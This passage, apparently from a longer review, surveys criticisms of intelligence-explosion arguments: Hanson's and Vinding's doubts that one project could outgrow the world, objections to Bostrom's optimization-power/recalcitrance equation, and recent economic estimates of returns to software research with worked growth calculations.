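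To settle such questions, Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its growth curves and say which ones history had ruled out. Somebody would then combine them in a common model and, most ambitiously, calculate the probability of each outcome. The paper does not do this, and Yudkowsky expected that even a completed effort would mostly give yes-or-no answers to a handful of questions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses his phrase but turns to economists' measurements of research returns, which it considers inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also uses a growth model of the kind Hanson had asked for.

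### One project against the world

When Hanson read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, he found the same problem he had found in Yudkowsky's views. He asked how a single project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could become better at improving software than everyone else combined, perhaps within weeks. He didn't discuss Bostrom's equation.

Hanson treated "intelligence" as average performance across many mental tasks. Each task draws on many modules, the specialized parts that evolution built into brains and programmers build into software. A system that innovates well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, so no single improvement can make it better at everything. He compared the idea of one project inventing superintelligence to the idea, in the year 1000, of a blacksmith forging "industry" and waving it about in the town square.

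The feedback that Bostrom described does not solve this problem by itself. Better software helps people write more software, but if it helps the rest of the world nearly as much, the project gains little on its rivals. The project could keep its discoveries secret, but then it would lose the revenue from selling them. In terms of Bostrom's equation, a project can win only if its total effort grows faster, relative to recalcitrance, than everyone else's, and a growing AI contribution doesn't guarantee that.

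Yudkowsky had answered in 2013 that countries leading in technology don't pull ahead indefinitely, because knowledge crosses borders, whereas early humans did pull away from chimpanzees, which could not copy their genes. He expected AI projects to be more like early humans, with secret research and designs too different for one AI to use another's improvements. Very large returns could also turn a lead of a few days into an unbeatable one. But he granted that open-source chess programs had progressed faster by sharing algorithms, and this had moved him somewhat toward Hanson's view. The dispute is therefore about how easily improvements spread, which optimization power doesn't measure.

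### Vinding's argument from the whole economy

Magnus Vinding, a writer on ethics and the reduction of suffering, developed a related criticism in *Reflections on Intelligence*, first published in 2016 and revised in 2024. *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from the book, addresses the more general claim that progress will explode once machines take over designing better machines. It does not mention optimization power or Bostrom's equation.

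Vinding replied that machines already help to design machines. He quoted the software engineer Ramez Naam, who in 2010 gave the example of the chipmaker Intel. Its engineers design chips on computers, so better chips help them design the next ones. This loop has not produced runaway growth, and Naam noted that both Intel and Google were growing more slowly in percentage terms as they got larger. Vinding argued that even such companies are small parts of a world economy they depend on entirely. If a million times as many agents suddenly began to write software, limits on hardware production and energy would soon hold them back. He therefore saw the question of whether intelligence can explode as basically the question of whether the economy can grow explosively.

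Intel is a weaker precedent than it looks, because its chips sped up the engineers' tools but didn't improve their brains. Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens when the designers improve too. He also expected an AI to start by changing its own code and renting computers, neither of which requires a new chip factory. Vinding's bottlenecks would eventually limit such an AI, but we can't infer from them how far it could get first.

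Vinding separately objected to the word "intelligence". People use it both for cognitive ability and for the ability to achieve goals in general, and he thought they often confused the two. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, their cars would go no faster and their power plants would produce no more energy. In a 2017 reply to two other writers, he compared intelligence to a country's GDP, a useful single number that summarizes countless things. Nobody expects GDP to explode when it reaches a certain level, and he saw no reason to expect a single threshold for FOOM either. Yudkowsky's definition of optimization power avoids the confusion, since it concerns only results. But it doesn't separate the mind's contribution to a result from that of the tools around it, as in the example of the village idiot with the bank password.

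### How these expectations have fared

Hanson wrote in 2014 that people were bad at making software that makes more software, and that software might rival human abilities "in centuries". His estimate was far too slow. Within about a decade, language models were writing working programs from descriptions in ordinary English. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI earned gold-medal scores on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. These systems also gained their range of abilities from training one large network on enormous amounts of data, which doesn't fit Hanson's picture of slowly accumulating modules.

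The argument about one project against the world doesn't depend on that forecast, and it has held up better. So far no project has left the rest of the world behind, and competitors have tended to catch up with a leading model within months. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. This is only partial evidence against Yudkowsky and Bostrom, because they were describing what happens after an AI takes over most of the work of improving itself, and people still direct that work.

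Vinding's record is also mixed. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, he wrote that the rapid growth in computing power for the largest AI training runs did not appear to have continued after 2018, but it did, and by 2023 the largest runs used many times more than in 2018. His doubts about an economic explosion have fared better so far, since the world economy grew by only about 3% a year from 2023 to 2025.

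Hanson and Vinding both keep the central argument in their later writing. In *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson calls the failure to test abstractions "my main criticism, which I've repeated often, of AI risk discussions". Vinding's 2024 edition still cites trends in hardware and economic growth as reasons to doubt an explosion. In a separate post on the implications of an AI-dominated future, he writes that sudden change is unlikely, and explicitly agrees with Hanson that even fast progress need not be concentrated in one system.

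## Criticism of Bostrom's equation from 2014 to 2026

Hanson and Vinding doubted that one project could outgrow the rest of the world. Other critics objected to Bostrom's equation itself, in which intelligence rises at a rate equal to optimization power (in the sense of effort) divided by recalcitrance. They complained that the terms have no units, so no observation could count against the equation.

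### An equation that fits every history

Bostrom pointed out that anyone who knows how much effort goes into a system and how fast it improves can calculate its recalcitrance. But if recalcitrance can't be found any other way, it is just whatever number makes the equation balance, and the equation will fit any history in which somebody makes an effort and intelligence rises.

Suppose that all the effort comes from the AI, so that O = I, that intelligence starts at 1, and that recalcitrance is I^k for some number k. The equation becomes

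dI/dt = I / I^k = I^(1 − k)

and k decides everything:

- If k = 0, recalcitrance is constant and I = e^t, which is exponential growth.
- If k = 1, recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence and I = 1 + t, a straight line.
- If k = −1, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises and I = 1/(1 − t), which is infinite at t = 1.

A forecaster who used Bostrom's equation to predict that intelligence would grow to infinity, and then saw it grow linearly, could keep the equation by saying that recalcitrance was higher than expected.

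Defining recalcitrance as a ratio doesn't by itself make the equation useless. Physicists also define electrical resistance as a ratio, voltage divided by current, and every component has some resistance at every moment. Ohm's law adds that the resistance of many materials stays the same when the voltage changes, which an experiment can refute. Bostrom's equation needs a similar claim about recalcitrance, made before the result is known.

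The equation also needs a scale for intelligence. In the exponential case, I = e^t, measuring intelligence by its logarithm gives t, which turns the explosion into a straight line without any change to the AI. The AI still puts in an effort of e^t but now gains only one unit of intelligence per unit of time, so its recalcitrance grows exponentially instead of staying constant. In the k = −1 case, the logarithm still goes to infinity, but measuring intelligence as 1 − 1/I gives a straight line.

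### Benthall's two attempts

Sebastian Benthall, a researcher at Berkeley's School of Information, criticized the term as empty in 2014, the year the book came out. In *What is optimization power, formally?* he wrote that he had looked up every reference to optimization power in the book's index and found only "an empty definition", which relied on other terms that were just as vague. This is a little unfair, because Bostrom did define the term as quality-weighted design effort, and effort has a meaning independent of the equation, though Bostrom didn't explain how to weight it by quality.

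One commenter, who had criticized the bits measure, replied that optimization power was a good informal concept, better than "intelligence", if nobody took it too literally. Another proposed treating the optimizer as a black box, like an ideal electronic amplifier that does whatever is needed to produce the required output. Benthall thought people's intuitions about FOOM came from metaphors like this. The known limits of computation apply to what happens inside the black box.

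In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall looked inside. The paper repeats that Bostrom supplied no units, but treats the equation as a useful way to spell out intuitions. It then lets recalcitrance rise with intelligence, just as effort does:

dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d)

As I grows, the constants b and d stop mattering and the rate of growth approaches a/c. Growth therefore becomes linear, and Benthall concluded that there would be no intelligence explosion. How reassuring this is depends on when growth becomes linear. If effort is I and recalcitrance is 1 + I/1000, an AI that starts at I = 1 grows almost exponentially until its intelligence is in the hundreds, and by the time its rate of growth levels off, it is improving about a thousand times as fast as at the start.

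Benthall also wrote, incorrectly, that Bostrom "does not mention the possibility of recalcitrance *increasing* in intelligence". In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that the easiest improvements often come first, which raises recalcitrance, and that recalcitrance may rise again after the early gains from a simulated human brain. He also says that a fast takeoff could happen even if recalcitrance increased moderately. The curves above support this. With k = 0.1, each doubling of intelligence takes about 7% longer than the last, so ten doublings take 14 times as long as the first, compared with 10 times if recalcitrance is constant. However, neither of Bostrom's two worked examples has rising recalcitrance.

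The paper's most original argument concerns prediction, which Benthall considered a necessary part of intelligence. If an AI can't do much to improve its own predictions, it can't explode. He modeled prediction as Bayesian updating, in which an agent starts with prior probabilities for its hypotheses and revises them as data come in. The agent could improve in four ways:

- It could calculate the update more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
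- It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start from a better prior, but a prior is by definition what the agent believes before it learns anything, so the agent has no intelligent way to change it.
- It could get better data, but for that it has to deal with the outside world, and nobody can say how hard that is without describing the world in question.

Benthall assigned infinite recalcitrance to the prior, and to accuracy and speed at their limits. But a limit slows a system down only when the system gets near it, and the paper doesn't estimate how far away these limits are. Speed is the easiest to check. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research organization Epoch AI, starts with software efficiency growing by 70% a year, which could not happen if programs already used their hardware about as well as possible. The argument about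 priors also applies only to an agent that keeps its own design. An AI that designs a successor can give it a better prior, as human engineers do when they choose a network's architecture. Benthall was right that better predictions need better data and hardware from outside, and he admitted that his argument as a whole was not decisive.

### Intelligence as a single number

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in October 2014. He objected to treating intelligence as "a potentially infinite quantity with a well-defined, one-dimensional value". Without this idealization, according to a passage quoted in *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, the case for a quick transition from human to superhuman intelligence is significantly weaker.

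MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replied that Bostrom relied on a single number only in a toy model, and that he had called his equations "intended for illustration only". Bostrom had also written that we would learn nothing about what an AI could do from finding out that it had an IQ of 6,455. MIRI preferred the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the argument, which replaces intelligence with programming ability. If people can build systems that program better than they do, those systems can build still better programmers, and any reasoning abilities that improve along with programming will take off too.

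The post on Davis's review suggested another solution, which was to keep effort as a single number, like money, and treat intelligence as a list of abilities, each with its own recalcitrance. Its author still expected a fast takeoff unless all the abilities that matter for further research ran into roadblocks.

One roadblock can be enough to prevent exponential growth, though. Suppose an AI has two abilities, programming and running experiments. Its skill at experiments is stuck at 1, and recalcitrance for programming is constant. If its research effort is the sum of the two abilities, programming grows exponentially. If research needs both, so that effort equals the weaker ability, effort stays at 1 and programming grows linearly. The single number is "inessential", as MIRI called it, only if a strong ability can make up for a weak one.

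An illustration like Bostrom's can show that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, but not that the assumptions are likely. It can answer someone who thinks explosive growth is incoherent, and it supports Bostrom's modest claim that feedback makes a takeoff faster than it would otherwise be. But Bostrom also wrote that a takeoff "will likely be explosive", and he needed evidence about recalcitrance to support that claim.

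MIRI defended vague quantities with a story about a Sumerian merchant who notices, soon after writing is invented, that good ideas lead to more good ideas. The merchant predicts that society's "knowledge level" will rise faster and faster, and is roughly right without being able to measure it. The analogy works for the direction of change, but Bostrom's chapter is about how long a takeoff lasts, and the merchant could not have said whether the acceleration would take a century or five thousand years.

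### Garfinkel and the replies

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, extended this sort of doubt to the classic arguments for AI risk as a whole in the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He was wary of drawing conclusions about real AI systems from abstract concepts and toy examples. He criticized, for example, the "brain in a box" scenario, in which a system with roughly human abilities suddenly appears in a world that has seen little advanced AI.

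Garfinkel compared finding a flaw in the argument to finding a gap in a mathematical proof. He said the argument "isn't necessarily getting the job done when it's taken at face value", but the intuition behind it may be right, and somebody may be able to fill the gap or drop the faulty assumption.

One commenter replied that the abstract argument for very fast progress was correct, and that people's only mistake was to assume the progress must come suddenly and in one particular AI. The commenter saw the early arguments as a rough sketch that later work filled in. Garfinkel answered that even the rough version might be false, because economists have not settled whether growth will ever become much faster. He added that the classic arguments also predicted that growth would be sudden, extreme and localized, which was what Yudkowsky and Hanson had disagreed about.

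*A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* objected that several of the arguments he criticized do not appear in *Superintelligence* or in the FOOM debate, and that a spoken interview gives no references. Howie Lempel, the interviewer, responded with links to Garfinkel's written versions. The objection matters for deciding who made which mistake, but it doesn't answer criticism of the equation, which appears in *Superintelligence* along with the growth curves Bostrom drew from it.

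### Thorstad on recalcitrance

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), asked whether Bostrom had given good reasons to expect high effort and low recalcitrance for long enough, without disputing the equation itself. He welcomed the detail of Bostrom's case but found the case insufficient.

Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. He argued that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking. He also warned of bottlenecks. If a tenth of a process cannot go faster, the whole can become at most ten times as fast.

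He found several of Bostrom's scenarios plausible but thought Bostrom read too much into them. For example, the first computer simulation of a human brain might well improve quickly, but nothing in the scenario shows that the gains would continue to superintelligence. He made the same criticism of Bostrom's scenario in which an AI reads the Library of Congress within weeks. That scenario has also become less plausible since, because language models learn from vast amounts of text during their initial training and so would have no unread library left when they reach human level.

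Bostrom's steeper growth curve assumes that recalcitrance falls. He based this on Moore's law and better software, which he treated as the result of roughly constant effort. According to a forum post titled *Summary*, Thorstad answered that fifty years of better hardware have brought diminishing returns in intelligence, so recalcitrance has probably been rising. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and Thorstad doubted that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cited a survey in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in tasks such as weather prediction, chess and Go.

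The evidence from games is weaker than it looks. The survey measured playing strength in Elo points, a logarithmic scale on which each 400-point gain multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in those odds.

Bostrom and Thorstad could both be describing the history of Moore's law correctly, because whether recalcitrance rose or fell depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Thorstad cites economists who found that keeping up the pace of Moore's law took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, so Bostrom's assumption of constant effort is wrong for hardware. Over the same period, doubling every two years multiplied the number of transistors on a chip, and the number added each year, by about 3 million. Recalcitrance therefore fell by a factor of about 165,000 if intelligence is proportional to the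 number of transistors, but rose 18-fold if intelligence is proportional to the logarithm of that number, since the yearly gain then stayed the same.

### Returns to software research

Economists can avoid this ambiguity by choosing a quantity that has a unit. Software efficiency is one, because a program is twice as efficient if it gets the same result from half the computing power. The returns to software research, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

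If AI does all the research and the hardware is fixed, each doubling of efficiency lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same computers.

1. To double efficiency, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.
3. Twice as many researchers are now doing that research, so the time it takes is 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as for the last doubling.

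If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each takes less time, and in theory infinitely many fit into a finite time. Diminishing returns of the kind Thorstad described are therefore compatible with an explosion. At r = 1.07, for example, each doubling takes 1.9 times as much research as the last, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes less time.

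This also makes it possible to estimate recalcitrance in advance. If I is software efficiency, the exponent k from the curves above is 1/r − 1. Bostrom's steeper example has k = −1, which no finite r can produce, because constant effort would have to keep doubling efficiency at the same pace forever. Any r above 1 would still give his qualitative result, but more slowly.

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Erdil and colleagues (2024) found values around 1.25 in fields such as computer vision and computer chess. *GATE* uses that figure but lets one of the two parameters behind it vary about tenfold, which would allow r to range from roughly 0.4 to 4. Eth and Davidson (2025), writing for the research organization Forethought, put r between 1 and 4. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, estimates r at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52 and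 a 56% chance that r is above 1. The other published estimates it lists all have central values between 0.8 and 4.

These differences are enormous once they compound. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.33 | about 3,600 years |
| 1.07 | 0.96 | 8.2 years |
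| 1.25 | 0.87 | 5.8 years |
| 2.52 | 0.66 | 2.9 years |
| 4 | 0.59 | 2.5 years |

The calculation assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If they get in each other's way or duplicate work, the threshold stays at r = 1, but progress speeds up or slows down more gradually. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* allows for this by defining r as λ/β, where λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. With r = 1.25 and λ = 0.4, the values from which *GATE* derives its other parameter, each doubling takes 95% as long as the last instead of 87%.

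*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives reasons to distrust the estimates themselves. The estimates are based on how efficiently AI systems can be trained, but the number of AI researchers a computer can run depends on how efficiently the trained systems run. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing very quickly, so some of the progress attributed to better software may have needed the extra hardware. If so, r would be lower when hardware is fixed.

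Full automation is a further assumption. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also models the period when some tasks still need people. It estimates that each doubling of research input cuts the share of such tasks by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the limit they place on research capacity about 11-fold. This suggests that gains in capability could matter more than gains in efficiency, but the interval for these returns, 0.60 to 8.22, includes 1.

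Two other measures come closer to Bostrom's own terms. The one for intelligence is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one scale. But a point on the index doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of research ability, so a steady rise in points could be exponential growth on another scale. The index alone isn't enough to determine which scale belongs in the equation.

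To gauge effort, a company could estimate the share of its AI research that its own AI leads. But that share doesn't measure the total amount of work or its quality. If it rose from almost nothing to a quarter, total effort would have grown by about a third if people contributed as much as before and the AI's work added to theirs, but might hardly have grown if the AI mostly replaced work that people used to do. The share would also exclude the work of chip manufacturers, universities and everyone else outside the company, which counts in Bostrom's crossover condition.
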